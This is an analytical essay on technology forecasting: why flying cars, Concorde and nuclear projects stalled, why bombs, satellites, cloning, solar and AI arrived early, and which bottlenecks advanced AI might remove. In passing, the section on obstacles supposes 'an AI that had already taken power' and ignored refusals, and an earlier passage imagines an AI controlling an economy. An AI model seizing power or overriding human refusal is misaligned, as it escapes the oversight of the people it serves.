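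Safety is harder to fix than power. Private and other non-airline flying in the United States has about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours. Cars cover perhaps 4 million miles in that many hours and have about 0.05 fatal crashes, so this kind of flying has roughly 20 times as many fatal accidents per hour. Accidents also endanger people on the ground. In 1977 a helicopter toppled over on the roof of the Pan Am building in Manhattan. Its broken rotor killed four people there and a pedestrian on the street below, and the rooftop service never reopened.

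The latest promise was for air taxis rather than private flying cars. Uber announced plans to carry paying passengers by 2023, but handed its air-taxi division to the aircraft maker Joby in 2020. Joby's electric aircraft is much quieter than a helicopter. NASA measured about 45 decibels as it flew over at 500 metres, which city traffic would usually drown out. But Joby and its rival Archer were still working towards American certification in early 2026, and two German competitors, Lilium and Volocopter, had run out of money. China has moved faster, certifying EHang's two-seat pilotless aircraft in 2023 and allowing the first operators to carry paying passengers in 2025, at first mainly on short sightseeing flights.

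Cost, including the cost of learning to fly, is still the main obstacle to private flying cars. Air taxi operators also have to persuade the neighbours of every landing site to accept them. A helicopter seat between Manhattan and Kennedy Airport costs about $200, and a quieter aircraft at that price would not replace many car journeys.

### What better design could change

| Technology | Main obstacle | What made it worse | What better design can offer |
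|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliners | Cost | Bans over land | Quieter booms, lower fuel use |
| Cheap nuclear electricity | Cost in the United States, logistics in France, refusal in South Korea | Slower growth in demand | Standard plants that crews can build repeatedly |
| Moon bases | Logistics | Falling budgets | Reusable rockets, recycling, local materials |
| Nuclear digging | Refusal | Good substitutes | Less fallout, but never none |
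| Picturephone | Weak demand at the price | Few people to call | Cheaper transmission |
| Flying cars | Cost | Noise, accidents, slow certification | Quieter rotors, automatic piloting |

None of the six was held back mainly by the lack of a discovery in basic science. Better design helps such technologies only if it makes them cheaper or quieter, or gives people a reason to drop their objections. Sometimes a small improvement is enough. In OTA's model of the New York to Paris route, about 35% of travellers would choose a supersonic flight if it cost 75% more than an ordinary one, but about 80% would if it cost only 25% more. Savings also compound, because a cheaper aircraft sells more copies and each copy then costs less to make. OTA calculated that if better technology cut fares by 10%, sales could rise from 100 aircraft to about 175, and the larger production run would bring the total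 fare cut to 17%.

Improving a technology does not necessarily win public consent. Project Plowshare's designers made their nuclear explosives cleaner, but people living nearby wanted no fallout at all. A noise limit like the FAA's is easier for engineers to work with because it specifies how quiet an aircraft must be.

### Hall's argument that regulation and culture were to blame

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist and nanotechnology researcher, disagrees with much of this account. His book *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018) argues that many of the technologies people expected in the 1960s were ready, or nearly so, and that regulators, lawsuits and a culture hostile to abundant energy stopped them. Energy use per American grew for generations, then levelled off in the 1970s. Hall finds that most of the predicted technologies that failed to arrive needed a lot of energy, while those that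 needed little, such as better computers and communications, tended to arrive.

American nuclear power is among his best examples. Costs fell until the late 1960s, then climbed steeply as the rules multiplied, sometimes forcing builders to redo finished work. The supersonic ban also supports his argument. It limited speed instead of noise, so for half a century a manufacturer that solved the boom problem would still have needed special permission to fly over land at supersonic speed, which gave companies little reason to try.

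Light aircraft provide a test of Hall's complaint, because Congress removed part of the burden he blames. American manufacturers delivered about 17,800 light aircraft and business planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They blamed lawsuits over crashes for much of the fall, and in 1994 Congress barred most suits over aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna resumed making small piston aircraft, and by 2000 deliveries had recovered to about 2,800. Lawsuits had clearly done harm, but most of the lost sales did not come back. Hall could reply that certification remained slow and expensive, and that by then fewer people were learning to fly.

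His explanation fits other cases poorly. Regulators did not block the Picturephone. Concorde was allowed to fly its most promising route, across the Atlantic, and governments were willing to absorb its enormous losses. Taylor could not find 500 buyers for a flying car that regulators had already approved. Ending Apollo was a political choice, which Hall might call a failure of ambition, but the government stopped funding the program rather than forbidding it.

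A simpler explanation for the pattern in energy use is that computing became millions of times cheaper and fuel did not. One would therefore expect machines that use a lot of energy to disappoint even in a country with few rules. Hall would answer that nuclear power should have made energy cheap. South Korea's experience shows that reactors could have cost much less than they did in the United States, but even very cheap electricity would not have fuelled Concorde or made a helicopter quiet.

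Regulation therefore seems to explain a good part of the American nuclear record and some of the decline in private flying, but little of what happened to the Picturephone or Concorde. The FAA's new rule should provide better evidence if it takes effect in 2027. If airlines then order hundreds of quiet supersonic jets, the ban will have mattered more than Concorde's losses suggest. Hall's explanation will look weaker if the jets meet the noise limit and airlines still buy only a few.

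## Technologies that arrived sooner than expected

A fair test of forecasting must count the technologies that arrived sooner than predicted as well as disappointments such as fusion power, moon bases and flying cars. Japan's surveys contain many early arrivals. Panels reviewed each of the first five surveys about twenty years later. According to Yokoo, 20% to 30% of the topics that the original experts had expected to take longer than that had already at least partly come true. The atomic bomb, communications satellites, cloned mammals, solar power and AI also came earlier than many experts expected, though not always earlier than everyone expected.

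### The atomic bomb

In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nuclei had split. The United States tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later, less than seven years after the discovery.

Many physicists had expected the atomic bomb to take far longer, if it was possible at all. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of useful power from atoms as "moonshine". After the discovery of fission, Niels Bohr argued that nobody could make a bomb without turning a whole country into a factory. German physicists in British custody at first refused to believe the news from Hiroshima. But a British government committee was too optimistic, concluding in July 1941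 that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, about a year and a half before it was.

By 1942 physicists understood the chain reaction fairly well, and the biggest problem was producing enough uranium-235 or plutonium. Nobody knew which method would work best, so the US Army paid for several at once. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee it built three kinds of plant to separate uranium-235, one of which used more than 1,100 magnetic machines. At Hanford in Washington State, three reactors made plutonium. The project cost about $2 billion, or very roughly $35 billion today, and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Bohr was therefore partly right that building a bomb would require turning the country into a factory.

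In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos were surprised to find that the simple bomb design they had planned for plutonium would not work. They switched to crushing a plutonium sphere with explosives, and tested that design a year later. They could solve problems like this with urgency and money because they knew the underlying physics. Early fusion researchers also had money, but they did not understand why their plasma leaked.

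### Communications satellites and exploratory engineering

The satellites that Arthur C. Clarke proposed arrived much sooner than he predicted. He first suggested them in a letter to the magazine *Wireless World* in February 1945, and guessed that they were perhaps half a century away. According to Lakdiva's *The 1945 Proposal by Arthur C. Clarke*, he forgot about the letter until radio engineers reminded him in 1968.

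Clarke's better-known article, *Extra-Terrestrial Relays*, appeared in October 1945. Long-distance radio depended on an unreliable layer of the upper atmosphere, and television could not use that layer at all (Clarke, 1945). A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator orbits once a day, so it stays above the same spot on the ground. Three of them, evenly spaced, can reach almost everywhere except the areas around the poles. Syncom 3 became the first satellite in such an orbit in 1964, according to UN News (2008). By 1969, commercial satellites were above the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans, completing the worldwide system Clarke had described.

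The hardware was very different from what Clarke had imagined. He wanted three crewed space stations, launched by versions of Germany's V-2 rocket or a larger one it had planned but never built, according to History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts Communication by Geosynchronous Satellites*. Radio equipment in 1945 used vacuum tubes, which a crew would have had to replace. The transistor, invented two years later, let engineers leave out the crew, and Syncom 3 weighed only about 39 kilograms in orbit. Meanwhile, the superpowers had paid for powerful rockets because they wanted missiles.

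Epoch AI uses Clarke's satellites and Tsiolkovsky's rockets as evidence that exploratory engineering can work. This means working out from known physics whether a device that nobody can build yet could work, and by what route. Tsiolkovsky's equation is a good example because it is so simple:

Δ*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

Here Δ*v* is the speed a rocket gains, *u* is the speed of its exhaust, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are its mass with full and empty tanks. Reaching orbit takes a Δ*v* of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air. Hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so a single-stage rocket must weigh about eight times as much full as empty. With gunpowder, whose exhaust speed is perhaps 1 kilometre per second, the full rocket would have to weigh about 12,000 times as much as the empty one. Anyone with the equation could see in 1903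 that hydrogen was the fuel to pursue, but no hydrogen-burning stage reached orbit until 1963.

Epoch AI says it picked both cases because they were successes, so the failures need to be counted too. One possible failure is physicist Gerard O'Neill's 1974 proposal for rotating space colonies. He thought the first, with 10,000 inhabitants, could be ready as early as 1988. Nobody has shown that his physics was wrong, but this kind of work is hard to score partly because a sound design that nobody builds for centuries looks much the same as one with a hidden flaw.

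Epoch AI argues that exploratory engineering is in some ways easier than forecasting, because it only has to show a plausible route, given enough resources, without giving a date. That seems right. Clarke, for example, got the orbit right but was about thirty years off on the date. The successes are therefore better evidence that a technology is possible than that it will arrive by any particular deadline.

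### Cloning a mammal

Experts in Japan's sixth national survey predicted that cloning livestock from an adult's body cell would become possible in 2015. Shortly afterward, in February 1997, scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, this way. She was born in July 1996, probably several months before the experts answered the survey.

The Roslin team took cells from a ewe's udder and starved them until they stopped dividing. They then removed the nuclei from unfertilized eggs and used electricity to fuse each egg with one of the udder cells. The 277 fused eggs produced 29 embryos fit to transfer, and those embryos produced one lamb. The team could not have predicted from existing theory that the success rate would be one in 277 rather than zero, but each attempt took few enough resources that they could find out by trying.

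The experts of 1971 had done better, expecting a similar technique for laboratory animals by 2000. Later experts may have been more pessimistic partly because two respected biologists, after failing to clone mice, declared in 1984 that cloning mammals by simply transferring a nucleus was biologically impossible. Another explanation, from Yokoo, is that a Delphi survey reports the median answer and so hides the few people who see a breakthrough coming.

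The 2015 forecast might have referred to a dependable technique rather than one cloned lamb. Even so, the predicted date was much too late, because in 1998 Japanese researchers reported eight calves cloned from one adult cow.

Biology produced most of the early arrivals in the Japanese record. In the 1992 survey, experts expected 46 life science topics to come true after 2010, but the panels judged that 29 of them had come true, at least in part, by the end of 2009. Energy and space had only one or two early arrivals each. Of 13 examples that came more than five years early, nine were in life science or medicine, including gene therapy and a direct link between brain and computer, but the panels graded all 13 as only partly realized. The same 1992 list included an HIV vaccine and a way to stop cancers spreading, which have taken longer than experts expected.

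### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the best-known official energy projections. Its 2010 outlook implied that the world would have about 85 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2017, but it actually had about 400 gigawatts, according to DW. The world added 98.9 gigawatts in 2017 alone, more than the total capacity the outlook had implied for that year.

The IEA then kept repeating this mistake. Each year it raised its starting point to match the latest figures but projected that annual installations would stay at about that level, as Koomey points out in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. The scenario he examined was meant to show where governments' policies would lead, so it was not exactly a forecast. But even the IEA's most progressive scenarios since 1993 vastly underestimated solar, according to pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically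 underestimates solar PV development* (2025).

Commercial analysts forecast solar growth little better than the International Energy Agency (IEA) did. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual solar installations to peak at 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. About 600 gigawatts were installed in 2024. By then the IEA had changed its view considerably, and its 2024 outlook projected that solar would become the world's largest source of electricity by 2033, according to Evans and Viisainen's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (2024).

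What the flat projections missed was the link between production and price. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. For solar panels, the same rule can be written as

*C* = *C*₁*x*^(−*b*)

where *C*₁ is the cost of the first unit, *x* is the total number made so far and *b* measures how fast people learn. Between 1976 and 2019 total solar capacity doubled nearly 21 times, and the price of a panel fell from about $106 a watt to $0.38, after inflation. That is a fall of about 24% per doubling.

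Solar panels get cheaper each time the total number installed doubles. Suppose the world has installed four years' worth of panels at the current rate. If that rate stays flat, the total doubles after four years and again after another eight, so the price falls by about 42% in 12 years. If installations grow by 40% a year, the total soon doubles about every two years, and six doublings cut the price by 80%. Cheaper panels attract more buyers, which keeps installations growing. Governments started this loop by paying for solar when it was still expensive. From 2000, for example, a German law guaranteed owners a good price for their solar electricity for 20 years. Chinese manufacturers later built huge factories to meet the demand.

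Increased production may not explain all of the fall in cost, because research continued during the same years. In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues compared forecasting rules on 62 technologies. Wright's rule, which predicts cost from cumulative production, did best, but a simple trend over time did almost as well. In AI scenarios, a faster build-up would bring cheap products sooner if making more units lowers the cost, but mass production alone would help less if the savings depend on years of separate research.

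At least one forecast for solar power was too optimistic. In 1977, Japanese experts expected that by 1995 there would be materials for solar cells with over 20% efficiency, at no more than a thousandth of the 1977 price. Panels reached roughly that price around 2024, almost thirty years late.

Unlike solar, two other green technologies fell short of forecasts. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from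 the air, by a factor of at least 30.

### AI progress against forecasts

The same people greatly underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. An earlier group of forecasters had also badly underestimated progress on two of these tests, according to *AI forecasting two years in*.

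Mathematical research was a harder test for AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians had solved only one before 2026. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report from a forecasting panel, found that in the summer of 2025 the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI set about 10,000 AI agents to work on the problem concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents solved it within 88 hours, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

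The 2027 forecast was less wrong than it looks, because the question required the Clay Institute to recognize the solution, which it does only two years or more after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2027 only a 2% chance for this reason, but put 2030 at 40%. He was influenced most by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, though another company solved one first.

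On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer code and that independent mathematicians checked it with several programs. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

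In July 2026, the expected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s. Just before the announcement, it was 2035. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, warns that many users don't update their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though still much later than 2026.

People who followed AI closely made fairly accurate forecasts over shorter periods. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people forecast how AI would progress during 2025, and most of them expected very capable AI fairly soon. Their median forecast for a test of extremely hard mathematics was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. They were slightly too optimistic about a programming test and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity one. Their largest error was about revenue,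 as they expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined $16 billion a year on an annualized basis, and the companies reached $30.4 billion.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a formal proof, a failed attempt uses only computing time, and nobody has to build anything. One version of Claude took 30 hours to convert the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If all 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, about what 440 people would work in a year. No laboratory could compress a year of growing cells or testing metals in the same way. Williams also says the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding.

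### What the early arrivals had in common

Each of the five had an advantage that allowed quick progress. The US government was a committed buyer for the bomb, and it and others paid for early satellites. The Roslin team could make hundreds of attempts. Solar panels are small and identical, so manufacturers could improve them over billions of units while the price fell steadily. AI models are easy to copy, and a proof does not need to be manufactured.

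None of these advantages is enough by itself. Two governments backed Concorde for decades, Picturephones were small, identical units, and chemists can make and test possible superconductors fairly cheaply. Five successes chosen in hindsight cannot show how much each advantage helps. That would require counting the failures that had the same advantages.

The technologies that arrived early also started close to something that already worked or that existing theory covered. Physicists had measured fission before the Army built its plants, and solar cells had powered satellites since 1958. Even Dolly the sheep, the most surprising of the physical cases, came a year after the same institute had cloned sheep from embryo cells. Some technologies in superintelligence scenarios are much closer to working examples or existing theory than others.

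| Technology | Advantages it shares | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose robots | Identical units, falling prices, eager buyers | Reliability in everyday work |
| Cures for most diseases | Cheap trials in cells, eager buyers | Quick trials in people |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Tiny, identical parts | A first working machine to improve |
| Dyson swarm | Identical units, cheap solar cells | A buyer, and factories in space |
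| Near-light-speed probes | Possibly small units | A buyer, quick trials, a working engine |
| Digital minds | Easy to copy once one exists | A working emulation of a human brain |

Robots are the most similar to solar panels. Medicine is a mixed case, although Covid vaccines showed that human trials can go much faster in an emergency. The other four have no working version that engineers could improve by making more units.

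An AI that controlled a large economy could supply some of what a Dyson swarm lacks. It could commit to buying one, which no government wants to do, and put millions of copies of itself to work on the design. The closest precedent for such an effort is the atomic bomb. The Army took charge of the project in the summer of 1942 and had a working weapon three years later, with the physics largely understood at the start. To develop nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft in Cotra's "year or two", an AI would have to work faster than that on harder problems. AI might think far faster than the scientists at Los Alamos, but much of those three years went into building and running the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

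## Judging which obstacles advanced AI would remove

Forecast technologies have failed to arrive because of physical limits, missing knowledge, cost, logistics, weak demand, refusal and substitutes. If AI could supply almost unlimited expert thinking, it would largely remove some of these obstacles and barely reduce others. People who expect superintelligence to deliver new technologies within a few years disagree with those who expect it to take decades mainly about how much delay would remain.

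### What more thinking does to each obstacle

Advanced AI would not remove physical limits. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists several that would bind any superintelligence, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. It adds that such limits are rarely useful for predicting what a superintelligence could do in practice. For example, no computer could search every possible game of chess, but a program can play superbly without doing so. An AI might also find a way around a limit that applies to only one design.

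AI should help most where the obstacle is missing knowledge, at least when people could work out the answer from what they already know. Mathematics is the easiest case, as the proofs of 2026 suggest. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) contrasts mathematics with drugs and materials, where an AI might design a candidate in hours but people would need years to make and test it. In biology, much of the time is spent waiting. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and some experiments give no useful result until the animals have grown old (Blekhman, *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*).

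Some costs come mostly from planning and supervision. Supervising workers, for example, helped make American nuclear plants expensive, and AI could presumably do some of that work more cheaply. Concorde's fuel bill would be harder to reduce, because an AI would have to design a much more efficient aircraft, and physics limits how efficient an aircraft can be. Solar panels became cheaper partly because manufacturers made billions of them, and production on that scale requires factories as well as ideas.

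Logistics is similar. An AI could plan a supply line, write repair manuals and train staff. But it would have needed robots to make sound welds at the French reactor at Flamanville, where suppliers were out of practice.

Weak demand would be less of an obstacle if AI made people much richer, since they could then afford things they now do without. Greater wealth would not have helped the Picturephone much, because even a rich customer had hardly anyone to call with it. An AI that controlled its own money could also be a customer.

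More intelligence does little when the obstacle is that people won't allow something. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* gives the example of London's housing shortage. Builders have known how to construct homes for centuries, but planning rules and neighbours' objections stop them. An AI could write a planning application in minutes, but the council would still meet on its usual day. Fixed schedules can delay even urgent decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions that American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they had to give 15 days' notice.

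However, refusal stops only people who comply with it. A secret weapons programme does not seek permission, and neither would an AI that had already taken power. This obstacle therefore delays the promised benefits of AI more than the dangers.

Advanced AI might make substitutes a bigger obstacle. If AI speeds up research everywhere, it also speeds up work on the alternatives to any particular technology. A predicted technology such as a Dyson swarm would then be more likely to be passed over for something better, though people would still get what they wanted it for.

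### The argument from research effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their "century in a decade" on how quickly AI could increase the world's total research effort. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each year the models need about a tenth as much computing for the same performance. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many equally capable AI researchers as the year before. That is growth of 2,400% a year, or 600 times the human rate. Once AI did as much research as all humans combined, total research effort would grow almost as fast as AI research effort.

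Progress would not speed up in proportion, for two reasons. People tend to make the easier discoveries first, so each advance takes more work than the last, which economists call "fishing out". Researchers who work at the same time also duplicate each other's efforts, or "step on toes". Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. (It is a coincidence that the number 600 appears twice.)

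A rough check gives a similar figure. At 4% a year, human research effort would grow about 50-fold over a century. Making the same progress in a decade would take ten times as much effort at every stage, so effort would have to reach about 500 times its original level by the end, even if researchers never duplicated each other's work.

Their cautious scenario assumes that companies can no longer make training runs bigger and that AI does not set off a feedback loop by improving its own software. AI research effort would still grow fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. Their model converts this into more than three hundred years of progress.

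MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments, equipment and manual work would slow research down. They allow for this by supposing that a century of progress would take ten times as much thinking as the model implies, or about a 10,000-fold increase in round numbers. Ten million is a thousand times more than that. (At one point the paper gives ten billion for the cautious scenario, but ten million is the figure in its table and the one that fivefold growth produces.)

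The factor of ten is an important assumption. It holds only if researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder. If they need an experiment's result, a million times more thinking helps no more than ten times more. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of a scientist who has to summarize papers and pipette liquids into test tubes. Even if AI summarizes the papers instantly, the next paper still has to wait for the pipetting. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the general point that growth may depend on whatever is essential but hard to improve.

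### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed the same problem in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he uses the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from extra pilots once it has run out of planes. He proposes studying the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a further increase in intelligence would help with a given task. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive web page about the essay, lists five factors that he thinks limit those returns:

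- Experiments take real time.
- Some problems need data that nobody has yet.
- Some systems are intrinsically complex, and therefore hard to predict.
- People may resist a change, or the work may be impossible without them.
- The laws of physics rule some things out.

Amodei thinks AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, although he names data, the speed of the physical world and complexity as the main challenges in biology, according to Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*. He expects these factors to limit AI heavily at first, but he also expects AI to find ways around many of them later. Someone could accept his whole list and still expect decades of delay, because the list does not show how long each factor would hold AI back.

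### Speed limits between invention and everyday use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the transformative effects of AI to take decades. They call their view "AI as normal technology", meaning that AI will spread through society much as electricity and the internet did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their work, Narayanan describes four stages and what limits the speed of each.

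| Stage | Example | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Language models | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Making a capable model reliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning how to use it, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Changing organizations, laws and norms |

Slow adoption can also slow invention. Narayanan thinks AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. Forethought, the research group that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, expects data shortages to matter less. It considered the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job, but was sceptical that this or any other lack of data would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating.

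Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the problems this causes have become obvious. They also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made fast, while the bottlenecks remain. In a footnote, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

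According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), people who expect rapid adoption reply that a highly capable AI might adapt itself to each organization, learn on the job and solve the problems that arise when it is introduced. They also point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, whereas electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that two months is too short for people to change how they work, and that ChatGPT apparently took another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start would not show that AI is like earlier technologies.

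Ajeya Cotra's reply matters more for the technologies in superintelligence scenarios. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Narayanan, she said she was less interested in when the most cautious employer adopts AI than in where its first explosive effects appear. AI companies could use their systems almost entirely for their own research, so outsiders might see little until late. Narayanan agreed that he would substantially change his views if AI companies began letting AI make decisions across very broad areas.

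Cotra is right that a laboratory can invent something or build a first example without the rest of the world adopting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's later stages therefore matter mainly for technologies that have to be widely used.

### Why more researchers may not mean faster research

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) questions whether more researchers would mean faster progress. A factory owner can double output by doubling all the machines, workers and materials, but two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

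Standard growth models, including MacAskill and Moorhouse's, already allow for some duplication, but they assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current tools for dividing and coordinating work can put to use. If those tools can keep only 100,000 researchers busy, ten million researchers will achieve no more than 100,000 would.

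In AI research, part of this ceiling comes from computations that cannot start until earlier ones finish. More chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten any of them. The rest comes from coordination, since a million AI researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating work.

AI could also raise the ceiling by inventing better ways to coordinate. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual prediction of explosive progress still holds. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, the explosion is slower. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, AI may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied which of these is the case.

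He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. AI researchers could grow in intelligence as well as number, new copies could start work without years of training, and developers could eventually make a group of AIs think more diversely than a human team of the same size.

Trammell's argument weakens MacAskill and Moorhouse's large margin of safety, because having a thousand times more researchers than necessary is reassuring only if the extra ones can contribute. The historical evidence also comes from much smaller increases in the number of researchers. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at the same pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, which is weak evidence of what would happen if the number grew ten million-fold.

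Genewein and colleagues themselves draw a more optimistic conclusion from this estimate. They think better hardware, more investment and more efficient software together increase the effective computing power for AI about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after little more than a year. The growing difficulty of research might then be only a minor obstacle to AI progress.

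Genewein and colleagues apply this argument only to the thinking part of research. New ideas about the physical world still need physical tests, which are limited by how fast chemicals react and organisms grow. They call this the "embodied bottleneck". It would matter even more if AI cannot form fundamentally new concepts from human writing, because AI would then need to observe the world and run experiments to find new concepts as well as to test them. They consider it highly improbable, for example, that a model trained only on science from before Newton could have worked out general relativity.

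Governments might also deliberately slow AI down after accidents or a public backlash, although competition between countries could prevent this. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much each bottleneck matters, and they do not think anyone can currently say whether superintelligence would cure ageing or build Dyson spheres.

### How much faster a whole project could go

Suppose thinking takes up a share *f* of a project's time. AI makes the thinking *s* times faster, and everything else takes as long as before. If the project used to take *T*₀ years, it will now take

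*T*₁ = *T*₀ × (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it.

In a 30-year project that is 60% thinking, 18 years go to thinking and 12 to waiting for experiments, deliveries, construction and permits. If AI thinks 100 times faster, the 18 years shrink to about nine weeks, but the project still takes a little over 12 years, and even instant thinking could not get it below 12. The table gives the length of the same project for other values.

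| Share of thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.9 years | 21.1 years | 21 years |
| 60% | 13.8 years | 12.2 years | 12 years |
| 90% | 5.7 years | 3.3 years | 3 years |
| 99% | 3.3 years | 0.6 years | 0.3 years |

AI could make the project ten times shorter only if thinking took up at least 90% of the time, or about 91% if AI thinks 100 times faster. To finish in two years, the upper end of Cotra's "year or two", thinking would have to take up at least 93%. If the technology would otherwise take 300 years, it would have to take up more than 99%.

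When thinking makes up 60% of the work, speeding up the thinking 100 times instead of 10 times saves only about another year and a half. For projects like that, the share of the work that is thinking matters much more than how fast AI becomes.

### Whether AI could shorten the waiting too

Better thinking could also shorten the waiting, which the formula treats as fixed. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human research on choosing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. It could also reuse old data, run more experiments at once and replace some of them with simulations. A speaker in Works in Progress' *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines* imagines asking AI how to learn what we need to know about the human body with the fewest experiments. According to Semafor, laboratories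 with robots could work around the clock and do experiments that now take too long.

If these methods make the waiting *k* times shorter, the formula becomes

*T*₁ = *T*₀ × ((1 − *f*)/*k* + *f*/*s*)

With *k* = 4, the 30-year project takes about 3.2 years instead of 12.2, a reduction that no increase in thinking speed alone could achieve.

Whether a fourfold cut is realistic depends on what the 12 years of waiting consist of. Suppose they are six two-year rounds of experiments, each depending on the results of the one before. Better planning might reduce the six rounds to three, and the project would then take about six years. If a simulation replaced two of those three rounds, the project would take just over two years. The last round would be the hardest to give up, because engineers would want at least one real test of the simulation.

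Researchers can run the rounds at the same time, but the number of tests then grows quickly. If each round has ten options, three rounds in sequence take 30 tests. Testing every combination at once takes 1,000 tests for three rounds and a million for six. An AI that could rule out most options in advance would need far fewer.

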